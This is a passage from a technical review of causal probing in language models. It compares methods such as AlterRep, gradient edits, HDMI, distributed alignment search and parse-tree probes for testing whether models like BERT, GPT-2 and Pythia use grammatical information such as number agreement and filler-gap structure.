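Counterfactual edits don't guarantee natural embeddings either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a geometric reason. Suppose natural embeddings fill a disc of radius 1. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both in the disc, but combining the first entry of one with the second entry of the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside it. AlterRep similarly changes an embedding's scores along some directions and leaves the rest unchanged, so each part may be normal even though the combination never occurs in a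 real sentence. This is harmless if the later computation ignores the difference, for example because the next weight matrix maps it to zero.

The problem may also lie with the two removal methods rather than with removal in general. Researchers could test this by using validation probes to score Mean Projection and LEACE, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found to be more targeted than INLP.

### Gradient edits do better in earlier layers

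The ranking changed when Canby and colleagues edited other layers. All three gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 but less reliable in layers 10 to 12. Reliability was highest overall for FGSM and PGD at layer 4. INLP and R-LACE ranked last in nearly every layer.

A possible explanation is that BERT encodes number nonlinearly in early layers and more linearly in later ones. Early-layer embeddings still pass through many nonlinear steps, so they don't need to encode number linearly, but the last layer has to make the competing words easy to separate. Where number is already encoded linearly, a nonlinear probe offers little advantage and can cause extra damage.

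But the gradient edits score best mostly in layers where Lasri and colleagues found that removing number from the gap hardly affected the verb. They removed it with INLP. A counterfactual edit might have more effect, but later layers could still get the original number from other words. Canby and colleagues measured the effect on the verb only at the last layer, so high reliability at layer 4 shows that the edit changed what a probe detects there, but doesn't show that BERT uses that information.

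The version published in December 2025 also covers GPT-2 and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In it, Canby and colleagues conclude that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones. AlterRep's lead at BERT's last layer is therefore weak evidence for using several linear classifiers in general.

### Differences the comparison doesn't separate

AlterRep and the gradient methods both make counterfactual edits, but they differ in how many probes they use, whether those probes are linear, and how they limit the edit. AlterRep changes an embedding only along its classifiers' directions. The gradient methods limit how much each entry can change, but they can change all 768 entries. With a limit of 0.112 per entry, an FGSM edit that changes every entry has a length of about 3.1 for any sentence. Any of these differences could explain why the gradient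 edits disturbed the nearby noun more.

Three further edits would help separate them: AlterRep with one classifier, a gradient edit through one linear probe, and gradient edits through several nonlinear probes. Running AlterRep with one classifier and then with eight would test most directly whether several classifiers are worth using.

The study comes closest to such a test with INLP, where the strength setting is the number of directions removed, from 0 to 40. Removing more directions generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity, and reliability peaked at eight. Extra classifiers therefore had a drawback, but this result depends on the completeness of a removal, which is the least trustworthy of the scores.

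The study also does not establish how much of the damage comes from correlated training data, the cause Kumar and colleagues would predict. AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 shows that the edit affected the nearby noun. Researchers could test whether the correlation is responsible by training the editing probes on data without it and measuring how much selectivity rises.

### Limits of the validation probes

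A validation probe can miss the same information as the editing probe. If both rely on the cleaner of two copies of grammatical number, an edit to that copy will get a perfect completeness score even if BERT uses the other copy. Training the probes on different sentences wouldn't prevent this. At the last layer, AlterRep's edits reversed BERT's verb choices, which shows that they changed number information BERT uses, but there is no such check for the earlier layers.

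Selectivity measures damage to only one other property, the number of a nearby noun, and only in the 17% of sentences that have a suitable noun before the gap. An edit could ruin BERT's information about the verb's meaning and still get a perfect selectivity score. The validation probe for the nearby noun also isn't very strong. Its accuracy at the last layer was 88.4%, while always guessing singular would give about 82%, so it may miss some of the damage to that property.

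Results at the last layer are also hard to interpret because BERT predicts the missing word directly from the embedding at the gap. BERT chooses the correct verb 98.6% of the time, so a validation probe could get close to its 99.4% accuracy on the subject's number just by detecting which verb BERT is about to choose. An edit meant to change the subject's number may therefore directly change BERT's choice of verb. A reversed verb shows that the edited directions affect the output, but not that BERT derived the verb from the subject.

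### An edit made without a probe

In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) introduce hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), which computes the edit from the model's output scores instead of using a probe. They argue that a probe's boundary may not match the way the model uses a property.

Take *The key ___ on the table*. A next-word model scores each possible word by multiplying the last embedding $h$ by that word's output vector and adding a constant. To make the subject plural, HDMI increases the gap between the scores of *are* and *is*. At the last layer, the gradient of this gap is always $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$, the difference between the two output vectors. Every gradient step therefore adds the same vector, and $K$ steps of size $\eta$ give

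$$h' = h + \eta K\,(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}).$$

This increases the gap by $\eta K\,\|w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}\|^2$, which is positive whenever the two vectors differ. Khorasani and colleagues used 30 steps of size 1.

An edit designed only to raise the score of *are* can raise the score of *is* even more. If the vector for *is* were twice the vector for *are*, for example, the score of *is* would rise twice as much. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, dropping the term for the original verb reduced completeness from 0.94 to 0.74 and hardly changed selectivity.

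Khorasani and colleagues tested the method at the last layer, using the same Wikipedia agreement data and the same three measures. The table gives reliability.

| Method | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.872 | 0.892 |
| AlterRep | 0.774 | 0.488 |
| FGSM | 0.424 | 0.610 |
| PGD | 0.469 | 0.609 |

(An appendix gives PGD's score on Pythia as 0.469, the same as on Llama, which is probably a copying error.)

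AlterRep beat the gradient edits on Llama but not on Pythia. On Pythia, its completeness was almost perfect, but its selectivity was only 0.32. So even at the last layer, which design works better depends on the model. HDMI's advantage over AlterRep also came from selectivity, since AlterRep had slightly higher completeness in both models.

The comparison gives HDMI an advantage because it receives both forms of the verb for each sentence. It can use a different direction for *lock* and *locks* than for *is* and *are*, while AlterRep has to use the same directions for every verb. Khorasani and colleagues also ran AlterRep with 32 classifiers, four times the number that worked best for INLP in BERT, which may have contributed to AlterRep's low selectivity on Pythia.

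HDMI also scored high on most of the other constructions tested, but these scores are less informative. Edits had to leave the type of the most recent preposition unchanged. This type never varies in sentences built from a template without prepositions, so a validation probe would tend to give the same answer before and after any edit. That probably explains many of the perfect selectivity scores, which the other methods often achieved too. HDMI was less reliable than FGSM on a Llama test in which a phrase such as *who* takes the place of a subject, scoring 0.635 compared with 0.958.

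### Can an edit based on the output show use?

HDMI makes *are* more likely relative to *is* by construction. The same formula would make *banana* more likely relative to *is* if it used the output vectors for those two words, but that would not show how the model normally chooses the word. A change in the probabilities of *are* and *is* is therefore not evidence that the model uses grammatical number.

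Khorasani and colleagues score HDMI only with validation probes. This reverses the usual roles, since the model's output determines the edit and a probe tests it. High completeness shows that changing the model's preferred verb also changes the subject number that the probe predicts, which suggests that the probe and the model's output depend on some of the same information. At the last layer, however, this is unsurprising, because the probe may be detecting the model's preferred verb.

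An edit optimized on the output could provide evidence of use if it also changed something it wasn't optimized for. For example, researchers could compute an edit at the subject in an early layer using only *is* and *are*, and test whether it also changes *locks* to *lock* and *itself* to *themselves*. An edit that only promoted the word *are* would be unlikely to change these other words.

Such a test would have to intervene at a layer before the model selects a verb. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* points out that causal probing can't determine which of two properties is responsible for a behavior when editing either one has the same effect. At the last layer, "the subject is plural" and "the next word is a plural verb" are two such properties, since they are either both true or both false in every sentence where the model gets agreement right.

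## Choosing a single direction by its effect on the model's output

Like HDMI, distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the model's output to choose a direction, but it does so only during training and then applies that one direction to new sentences. Edits along this direction usually change predictions far more than edits along an ordinary probe's direction. However, DAS can learn to produce outputs that have nothing to do with grammar, so a large effect is weak evidence that the model uses the property. Edits along a single ordinary probe's direction often have nearly as much effect as replacing the whole embedding, so ordinary probes do better than the comparison with DAS suggests.

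### Swapping one value between two sentences

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared DAS with ordinary probes and other methods on 29 tasks. They adapted 28 of these from SyntaxGym, a set of tests of whether language models' expectations follow English grammar. (Khorasani and colleagues later scored HDMI's reliability on the same data.) Each task consists of pairs of sentence openings that differ in one feature and call for different next words:

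- *The author near the senators* → *is*
- *The authors near the senators* → *are*

SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per test, too few to train on, so Arora and colleagues turned the items into templates and recombined their words. They gave each method 400 training examples and 100 test examples, and ran the comparison on nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Both members of every pair are in the training data, so the subject's number is not correlated with the other words. This removes the main cause of the failures that Kumar and colleagues described.

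Let $b$ be the embedding of a word in the first sentence, $s$ the embedding at the same position in the second, and $a$ a direction of length one. The edit is

$$h' = b + (a \cdot s - a \cdot b)\,a.$$

The intervention replaces the first sentence's value along $a$ with the second sentence's and changes nothing else. Unlike AlterRep, it doesn't require choosing a strength, because the new value comes from a real sentence.

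For example, take $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = (2, 1)$ and $s = (1, -2)$. The value along $a$ is 2 for $b$ and $-1$ for $s$, so the edit subtracts $3a$ from $b$ and gives $(0.2, -1.4)$. Swapping the whole embedding would give $(1, -2)$.

The score for an edit is a log odds ratio:

$$\log\left(\frac{P_{\text{before}}(\textit{is})}{P_{\text{before}}(\textit{are})} \times \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\textit{are})}{P_{\text{after}}(\textit{is})}\right).$$

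If *is* falls from 60% to 10% while *are* rises from 20% to 50%, the score is $\log(3 \times 5)$, or about 2.7. An edit with no effect scores zero.

### How each method picks its direction

All the methods use the same swap and differ only in how they choose $a$:

- A linear probe uses the weights of a classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of sentence.
- Difference of means uses the line between the two class means.
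- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts that line for correlations between the embedding's entries. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same correlations and spread, this gives the best possible linear classifier.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels and picks the direction along which the embeddings vary most.
- The k-means method also ignores the labels. It splits the embeddings into two clusters and uses the line between their centers.
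- DAS starts from a random direction, performs the swap, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent to make the second sentence's next word more likely.

Only DAS uses the model's predictions to choose a direction. The other methods could choose one that classifies well but has little effect on the model. In the earlier example, the embedding is $(s+n,\ n)$, where $s$ is number and $n$ is noise, and the best classifier has the direction $(1,-1)$. Suppose the model's output depends only on the first entry, and two sentences have the same noise but opposite values of $s$, 1 and $-1$. For the sentence with $s=1$, swapping along the best classifier's direction lowers the first entry by only 1, while swapping along $(1,0)$, the direction of the line between the class means, lowers it by the full 2.

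### DAS scores highest

For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the word position where the edit had the largest average effect, then averaged those effects over the layers. The table gives results for four of the nine models, averaged over all tasks. The last column gives the results of swapping the whole embedding.

| Model | DAS | Probe | Difference of means | PCA | LDA | Random | Whole embedding |
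|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 1.40 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 1.26 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 3.17 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 2.07 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 4.23 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 1.81 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 4.20 |

These values are logarithms, so the odds themselves differ far more. In the largest model, the probe's direction typically changed the odds by a factor of about 31, and the direction found by DAS changed them by a factor of about 21,000.

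LDA barely beat random directions, even though it uses the labels. With 400 examples, it probably can't estimate the correlations in a large embedding well, but it also failed in the smallest model, whose embeddings have only 128 entries. LDA would fail there too if adjusting for correlations turned its direction away from the one the model uses.

The probe's effect also depended on how Arora and colleagues trained it. In the 70-million-parameter model, penalizing large weights raised its score from 1.72 to as much as 2.70. They did not establish why, but a strong penalty may pull the classifier's direction toward the line between the class means, which is the better direction for editing in the example above. Someone tuning a probe only for accuracy would have no reason to look for this improvement.

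### Training DAS to produce *dog* and *give*

DAS may outperform the other methods because it finds the model's own mechanism, or because it finds some direction that produces the required word, whether or not the model normally uses that direction. To distinguish these explanations, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. After *John walked because* and *Jane walked because*, they replaced the expected words *he* and *she* with *dog* and *give*. The model has no grammatical rule that links male names to *dog*, so an edit that produces this pattern can't depend on such a rule.

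They subtracted the score with arbitrary words from the score with the real ones. They call the result selectivity, but it is a version of the control-task gap.

| Model | DAS | Probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1B | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS keeps a lead only in the three smallest models, and its lead in the third smallest is 0.01. In the largest model, DAS loses about three quarters of its original score. DAS even had an effect on Pythia-1B before the model was trained.

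A two-entry embedding shows how this can happen. Let the first entry be 1 for singular and $-1$ for plural, and suppose it has no influence on the choice between *dog* and *give*. Increasing the second entry makes *give* more likely, but it is 0 in both sentences. Swapping the whole embedding changes $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$, which doesn't affect the choice. Swapping along $(-0.71, 0.71)$ instead gives $(0, 1)$, which makes *give* more likely. The edit has turned a difference in the first entry into a change in the second. There is no reason for a probe's direction to include the second entry, because it doesn't help to distinguish the sentences. DAS includes it because its training rewards making *give* more likely.

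The same problem can arise with real labels. Suppose the model's later layers were linear, with weights $w$ on the embedding, and let $d = s - b$. Swapping the whole embedding then changes the output by $w \cdot d$. Swapping along the best single direction changes it by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|w\|\,\|d\| + w \cdot d\big),$$

which is larger unless $w$ and $d$ point the same way. The best direction lies halfway between them, so training for the largest effect generally returns neither the direction in which the sentences differ nor the one the model reads. Real layers aren't linear, but this may help explain how DAS could score more than twice as high as swapping the whole embedding.

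The control shows that DAS could have bypassed the grammatical mechanism on the real tasks, not that it did. It also treats the methods differently. DAS learns a new direction for *dog* and *give*, while the probe keeps its original direction because the two classes of sentence haven't changed.

The control words also aren't always arbitrary. One task uses *What the young man did was* and *What the young man ate was*, and the control word *give* is a good continuation of the first. This probably explains why the probe's gap on that task in the largest model, 10.39, is far above its original score of 4.53. Leaving out the two tasks of this kind lowers the probe's average gap from 3.79 to about 3.3, still well above DAS's 2.5.

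### How much a single probe's direction can do

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the results for five tasks in the largest model:

| Task | DAS | Probe | Whole embedding | DAS, gap | Probe, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The guard(s) behind the managers* → *is/are* | 4.93 | 4.16 | 4.56 | 3.58 | 5.83 |
| *The guard(s) that the customers hated* → *is/are* | 5.82 | 6.16 | 5.55 | 4.40 | 8.22 |
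| *I know that/what the uncle grabbed* → *him*/period | 11.15 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 1.27 | 2.26 |
| *No/The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown* → *any/some* | 10.46 | 3.73 | 4.03 | 1.16 | 4.13 |
| *While the/The lawyers lost the plans* → *they*/period | 18.25 | 2.52 | 5.42 | 5.45 | 1.47 |

In the first four tasks, changing the embedding along the probe's single direction did about as well as swapping the entire embedding, so adding more classifiers at the same position could hardly have made the edit more faithful to the second sentence. This is good evidence for the single-probe design when the training data consist of matched pairs and the new value comes from a real sentence. It doesn't cover copies of the same information at other word positions, because swapping the whole embedding at one position leaves those in place too.

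In the last task, however, the probe's direction had less than half the effect of the whole embedding, so other directions matter there, and a series of classifiers might find some of them. DAS also keeps an advantage over the probe on this kind of task after the control. In the largest model, DAS had a bigger gap than the probe in 10 of the 29 tasks, and nine of those concern temporarily ambiguous sentences or whether an opening clause is subordinate.

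DAS and probes mostly found the important information in the same places. In Pythia-1B, the negation in *No consultant that has helped* first had its effect through *that*, then through the auxiliary verb in the middle layers, and later through the main verb. Training checkpoints show that this route developed in stages. At step 1,000, the information went almost directly from *no* to the main verb. The auxiliary became important by step 2,000, and *that* by step 3,000. Information about a missing object also came to pass through more words during training. As with grammatical number in BERT, editing only one of these words would work in some layers but not in others.

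### Directions shared across filler-gap constructions

A learned direction is less likely to be an artifact if it also works on sentences unlike those it was trained on. Boguraev and colleagues used DAS in this way for the filler-gap experiments mentioned earlier. In *I know who the man liked*, *who* is the filler, and the gap is the missing object after *liked*. The model should predict a period next, whereas after *I know that the man liked*, it should predict an object such as *him*.

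They used seven constructions, training on six and testing on the seventh in one experiment, and training on one and testing on all seven in another. Besides subject-verb agreement, they included a control that had the same next words as the filler-gap sentences. In this control, a period follows *Yesterday some man ran* and *him* follows *Yesterday some man liked*. A direction that only promoted periods should affect this control too, but transfer to the control was also significantly weaker than transfer between filler-gap constructions.

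However, the control with *ran* and *liked* is informative only at the verb. The two sentences don't differ in any relevant way at earlier words, so swapping their values there would have little effect along almost any direction.

Transfer also varied between constructions:

| Construction | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded questions after *know* or *wonder* | *I know who the man liked* | gained little from the others, but helped less frequent constructions |
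| Main-clause question | *Who did the man like?* | broad transfer |
| Relative clause | *The boy who the man liked was* | gained little and gave little |
| Cleft | *It was the boy that the man liked* | broad transfer |
| Pseudo-cleft | *Who the man liked was* | gained especially much |
| Topicalization | *Actually, the boy the man liked* | gained surprisingly little for a rare construction |

Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the model develops robust mechanisms for frequent constructions and reuses them for rarer ones that are similar enough. Relative clauses and topicalization don't fit the frequency pattern, and the researchers brought in similarity only after seeing the results. Transfer was also stronger when both fillers were animate or both inanimate, although animacy makes no grammatical difference in these constructions. Directions learned on one-clause sentences worked poorly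 around the first verb of two-clause sentences, but their performance recovered by the second verb.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, tested the role of frequency in a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on 100 million words. DAS scored 10.56 within main-clause questions and 9.79 within topicalization. Directions from topicalization scored 7.82 on questions, and directions from questions scored 6.21 on topicalization. A frequency account predicts the opposite, since questions are far more common. In later checkpoints, trained on more data, transfer had similar effects both ways.

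Desai and Nair treat scores above 8 as a sign of a strong causal mechanism, based on DAS's scores in CausalGym. But in the largest Pythia model, DAS scored about 10 when trained to produce *dog* and *give* in a filler-gap task, so the size of a score is weak evidence by itself. Comparing constructions is more useful, though the authors point out that periods and question marks could still confound the comparison.

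### From one language to another

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues extended the transfer test to 15 languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (August 2026). They trained DAS directions in one language and applied them in the others, using four models with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. The tasks were subject-verb number agreement, the choice of a pronoun's gender, and filler-gap sentences. Only seven languages had filler-gap data: English, French, German, Dutch, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian.

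In all three tasks, directions transferred between languages significantly better than they transferred to unrelated grammatical tasks or to arbitrary next words. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. For filler-gap sentences, the score fell by about 0.5 to 1.0 for each standard deviation of extra distance between two languages. Similar languages also tend to share word pieces and related words, so this pattern alone can't show that syntax is responsible, but directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

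A stricter control kept the grammar but changed the words that the edit should promote. For number agreement, the researchers replaced *is* and *are* with *has* and *have*, and the directions still transferred significantly better to the new words than to arbitrary ones. For filler-gap sentences, they replaced *the* with *a* and the period with a comma. Transfer to these replacements was mostly not significantly better than to arbitrary words, except at the verb in three of the four models and at the subject in one.

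The researchers attribute the weak filler-gap result to the small number of languages and to very high scores within each language, which make transfer look small by comparison. Both may be true, but a direction that depends partly on the particular words used in training would give the same result. The evidence for a direction shared across languages is therefore better for number than for missing objects. The researchers had no suitable second set of words for pronoun gender.

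### Shared attention heads, found without training

Kumon and Yanaka (April 2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* that earlier work with DAS hadn't properly tested whether the directions it finds generalize. They relied mainly on activation patching, which replaces a component's whole output with its output on the matching sentence. Patching has nothing to train, so it can't overfit to a set of examples.

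In Pythia-1B, the same three attention heads carried most of the information about the filler in all seven constructions that Boguraev and colleagues studied in 2025. Two are in layer 7 and one is in layer 9, counting from zero. The early layers process the filler, the heads move information about it to the verb, and later layers use that information to make a prediction. A control in which the model had to recall which country *Paris* or *Rome* is in gave a different pattern. The same heads stood out in 20 naturally occurring sentences with embedded questions.

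The model used these heads for relative clauses too, although relative clauses had looked rather isolated from the other constructions in the DAS results. Both results can hold because one head can carry different information in different constructions. Patching can show that the model uses the same heads for two constructions, but a direction that works in both is more direct evidence that the model encodes the filler the same way in each.

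A construction's frequency affected when the model learned it. The effects for embedded questions were close to their final strength by step 4,000, while the effects for pseudo-clefts, which were about 15 times rarer in one sample of English, were still below their final strength at step 10,000. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and two Gemma 3 models also had mechanisms shared across all seven constructions, though in Gemma 3 the effects were stronger for relative clauses than for the other constructions.

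Words such as *any* and *ever*, which need a suitable context such as negation, gave a different result. Kumon and Yanaka studied eight such contexts and found no common mechanism:

- After *No* (*No student has liked any*), information moved to later words in earlier layers than in other contexts.
- In conditionals (*if the guest eats any*) and superlatives (*the fastest kid that had liked any*), different components had the largest effect at the last word.
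- Two kinds of sentence with *only*, two kinds of question, and sentences with *all* completed the set, and the pattern of important components varied across it.

To check the filler-gap result, Kumon and Yanaka amplified the three heads and tested the model on BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences rose or stayed the same, including on types they hadn't used to find the heads. Accuracy also rose in several other areas of grammar, including agreement across a distracting noun. The heads may therefore do something more general than linking fillers to gaps, such as tracking which words belong together in a hierarchy.

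They then trained DAS on six constructions and tested it on the seventh, once with familiar vocabulary and once with a different template and entirely new vocabulary. Patching gave consistent results on both tests. DAS directions learned from the full embedding failed to generalize to the new vocabulary. Other learning rates and training lengths gave largely the same results, but each construction had only 200 training pairs, so more data might have helped.

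DAS came closer to the patching results when Kumon and Yanaka trained it on the output of individual attention heads. It still scored lower than patching on new vocabulary and somewhat overestimated the importance of later layers. A head's output has far fewer entries than the full embedding, so DAS has fewer ways to turn an irrelevant difference into the required word. An ordinary probe trained on the same outputs would be a useful comparison, because its training doesn't use that word.

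## Parse-tree probes in autoregressive language models

Autoregressive language models predict each word from the words before it. Unlike BERT, they can't use the verb that follows a noun when they embed the noun, and they make most of their predictions before the sentence is complete. Probes can still recover parse trees from these models, and using one kind of probe to edit GPT-2's internal representations changed its predictions in the way expected from grammar. Across many models, though, the accuracy of such probes is a very poor guide to how well a model handles grammar.

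### Parsing an unfinished sentence

Eisape and colleagues first trained the structural probe on GPT-2. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the predicted distances between words had a correlation of 0.85 with the true distances, the same as in BERT-base.

The predicted tree could also change partway through a sentence. In one example, after the words *Even though the band left the party*, the probe's tree connected *party* to *left* as its object. When the next word was *went*, its embedding fell between those of *left* and *party* in the probe's space. The minimum spanning tree then joined *party* to *went* and dropped the edge between *party* and *left*, although the embeddings of those two words had not changed.

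A spanning tree has to connect every word, however, so it can't leave *party* waiting for a verb. It also gives no probabilities. Eisape and colleagues therefore turned to a type of parser that builds a tree step by step and keeps the unfinished pieces on a stack. At each step, the parser either adds the next word to the stack or attaches one of the top two pieces to the other. This is how it handles *the band left the party*:

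| Step | Stack afterward (top at the right) |
|---|---|
| Add *the* and *band* | *the*, *band* |
| Attach *the* to *band* | *band* |
| Add *left* | *band*, *left* |
| Attach *band* to *left* | *left* |
| Add *the* and *party* | *left*, *the*, *party* |
| Attach *the* to *party* | *left*, *party* |

The two readings now require different steps. The parser can either attach *party* to *left*, making *party* the object, or add the next word, keeping *party* available as the subject of a later verb. The steps taken so far define the parse state, and a probe estimates the probability of each possible next step.

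Eisape and colleagues compared three designs. The geometric probe uses the structural probe's predicted distance $d$ between the head words of the top two pieces:

$$P(\text{add the next word}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\beta$ sets how sharply the probability changes around it. With $\tau = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a distance of 1 gives a probability of 12% and a distance of 3 gives 88%. If the parser attaches the pieces, their predicted depths determine which becomes the dependent.

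The MLP probe feeds the embeddings of the same two words into a small neural network, without assuming that distance matters. The no-stack probe combines a record of the earlier steps with a weighted average of all the embeddings so far.

Eisape and colleagues found that the MLP probe parsed better than the geometric one. The no-stack probe, which they trained only on the smallest GPT-2, predicted individual steps best but built less accurate trees than the MLP probe. They took this as a sign that GPT-2 represents syntax in a stack-like way.

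The MLP probe is weak evidence that GPT-2 keeps a stack, because a program outside GPT-2 maintains the stack and chooses the two words that the probe reads. The probe's accuracy shows only that the two words' embeddings indicate how the words are related. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) similarly objects that the probe assumes a specific mechanism that the language model is unlikely to encode.

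### Only the MLP probe steered GPT-2

Eisape and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 with gradient edits like those in the BERT experiments, using probes trained with 40% dropout. Each edit moved the model's embeddings toward one of the two parse states before it predicted the next word. An edit toward the subject reading should make *went on* more likely, and an edit toward the object reading should favor a continuation with a new subject, such as *we stayed*.

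Edits through the MLP probe had these effects at several layers of both the smallest GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL. The effect was clearest at layer 2 of the smaller model, where continuations that fit the subject reading became about eight times as likely. (Eisape and colleagues also give this as 3 nats, but an eightfold increase is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be twentyfold.) Edits through the geometric and no-stack probes did not change the predictions in the expected way.

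Each sentence also had two control continuations. *That was raging* fits both readings, and a period fits neither. The MLP probe's effects on these were harder to interpret, perhaps partly because the parser has to attach everything that modifies *party* before it can attach *party*. If the next words are *that was raging*, the parser must add them first even when *party* is the object of *left*. Adding the next word is therefore not specific to the subject reading, and an edit toward that step could reasonably make *that* more likely.

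The geometric probe alone would have provided no evidence that GPT-2 uses its parse. As with BERT, a neural network gave better edits than a linear map, but the designs differ in too many ways to attribute the result to linearity. Eisape and colleagues also caution that the effects are small in absolute terms, since a continuation can become eight times as likely and still be improbable.

They did not try a multiple-classifier edit. One would be fairly easy to build, because the choice between attaching *party* to *left* and adding the next word is binary, as AlterRep requires.

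### Probe accuracy and grammatical accuracy in 32 models

If models rely on the trees that probes recover, one might expect models with more accurate trees to be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one are autoregressive, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma. The others are BERT-style models or members of the T5 family, which processes input text with one network and generates output with another.

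The researchers trained three syntactic probes on each model: the standard structural probe, an orthogonal probe and a head-word probe. The orthogonal probe replaces the structural probe's matrix with a rotation followed by a rescaling of each axis. The head-word probe identifies the word that each word depends on, so the direction of each edge matters too.

They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, whose 67 test sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each cover 13 areas of English grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

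Some models may have better embeddings, which would raise both scores even if the two were unrelated. The researchers therefore trained a control probe to predict a distance unrelated to sentence structure, the one between two words' vectors in GloVe, an older system with one fixed vector per word. They compared only words with the same part of speech so that the control probe would not pick up grammatical categories.

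They then fitted a straight line through the 32 models' scores for each probe:

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

With a slope of 0.133, a model whose UUAS is 10 points higher is expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Adjusted $R^2$ estimates the share of the variation in BLiMP scores that the probe explains, and it can fall below zero when the probe explains nothing. The control probe did about as well as the two best syntactic probes. When the researchers trained it at the layers chosen for the head-word probe, its result was statistically significant (p = 0.031), though the slope was very small.

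A study of 32 models can easily miss a moderate relationship. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.57. Several of the models also belong to the same family, so they are not fully independent. The study is good evidence that UUAS does not reliably indicate how well a model handles grammar, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

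Only one of the 13 areas of grammar gave a significant result: anaphor agreement, the rule that *himself* or *themselves* must match the noun it refers to. Adjusted $R^2$ was 0.27 for the structural probe (p = 0.019 after correction for multiple tests) and 0.36 for the orthogonal probe (p = 0.002), but close to zero for the head-word probe. No probe predicted scores on subject-verb agreement or filler-gap sentences, where a parse should be especially useful.

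The researchers advise caution about the anaphor result because the control probe predicted scores on irregular word forms equally well, with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.30. GloVe distances shouldn't help a model choose between *broke* and *broken*, so isolated correlations like these can arise by chance. However, the control doesn't explain the anaphor result, because it didn't predict anaphor scores and the structural probe's result remained significant when the regression included both probes (p = 0.040). The result needs a test on new models.

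### Finding the edge that matters

A whole-tree score includes many edges that are irrelevant to the sentence pair. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, the critical edge joins *prints* to *aggravate*, which identifies the noun that the verb agrees with. The researchers checked these critical edges in four difficult test sets, two on agreement and two on filler-gap sentences.

For most models, the structural probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of the sentences in three of the four sets. This may mean that the two are unrelated, but the match rate also depends heavily on how often each is right. Suppose the probe finds the edge in 90% of sentences and the model chooses the right sentence in 50% of pairs. Even if the probe found the edge in every sentence the model got right, the two would match only 60% of the time, compared with 50% if they were unrelated.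 A correlation between the two outcomes, calculated separately for each model, would be easier to interpret.

The researchers also compared whole-tree scores within each model. In just 8 of the 67 test sets, at least five models had significantly higher UUAS on the pairs they got right than on the pairs they got wrong.

### Correlation across models and use within one

Suppose every model uses its parse to find the subject of a verb. Model A has a UUAS of 80% but often gets subjects wrong, while model B has a UUAS of 70% but makes its mistakes on other relations. Model B will be better at agreement, so the correlation between UUAS and agreement accuracy across models could be zero or negative even though every model uses its parse.

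The correlation could also be strong even if no model used the recovered tree, for example if longer training improved both the embeddings and the models' grammar. A claim that a model uses the tree is about how its predictions would change if its parse changed, and a correlation between two scores across models doesn't measure that.

Edits through the MLP probe steered both the smallest GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, which are among the 32 models. That result is consistent with the weak correlation. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* contains no interventions, on the grounds that its mostly negative results left no correlation to test for causality, but the lack of a correlation is not a reason to expect an intervention to fail.

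Hanna and Mueller made a more direct comparison inside Pythia-70M. They studied sentence openings such as *After the politician signed the bill*, which can continue with a comma if *bill* is the object or with *was* if it is a subject. Using sparse autoencoders, they identified the features that most affected the model's preference between the two continuations. They also retrained the MLP probe on Pythia and found the features that most affected the probe's choice between the two parses.

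The probe's most important features overlapped with the model's far more than random sets would. In layers 3 and 4, the probe's set included 35% to 45% of the model's. Some features in these layers detect objects, subjects or the ends of clauses. The overlap was higher in the initial word vectors, at 60% to 80%, but most features there just detect particular words.

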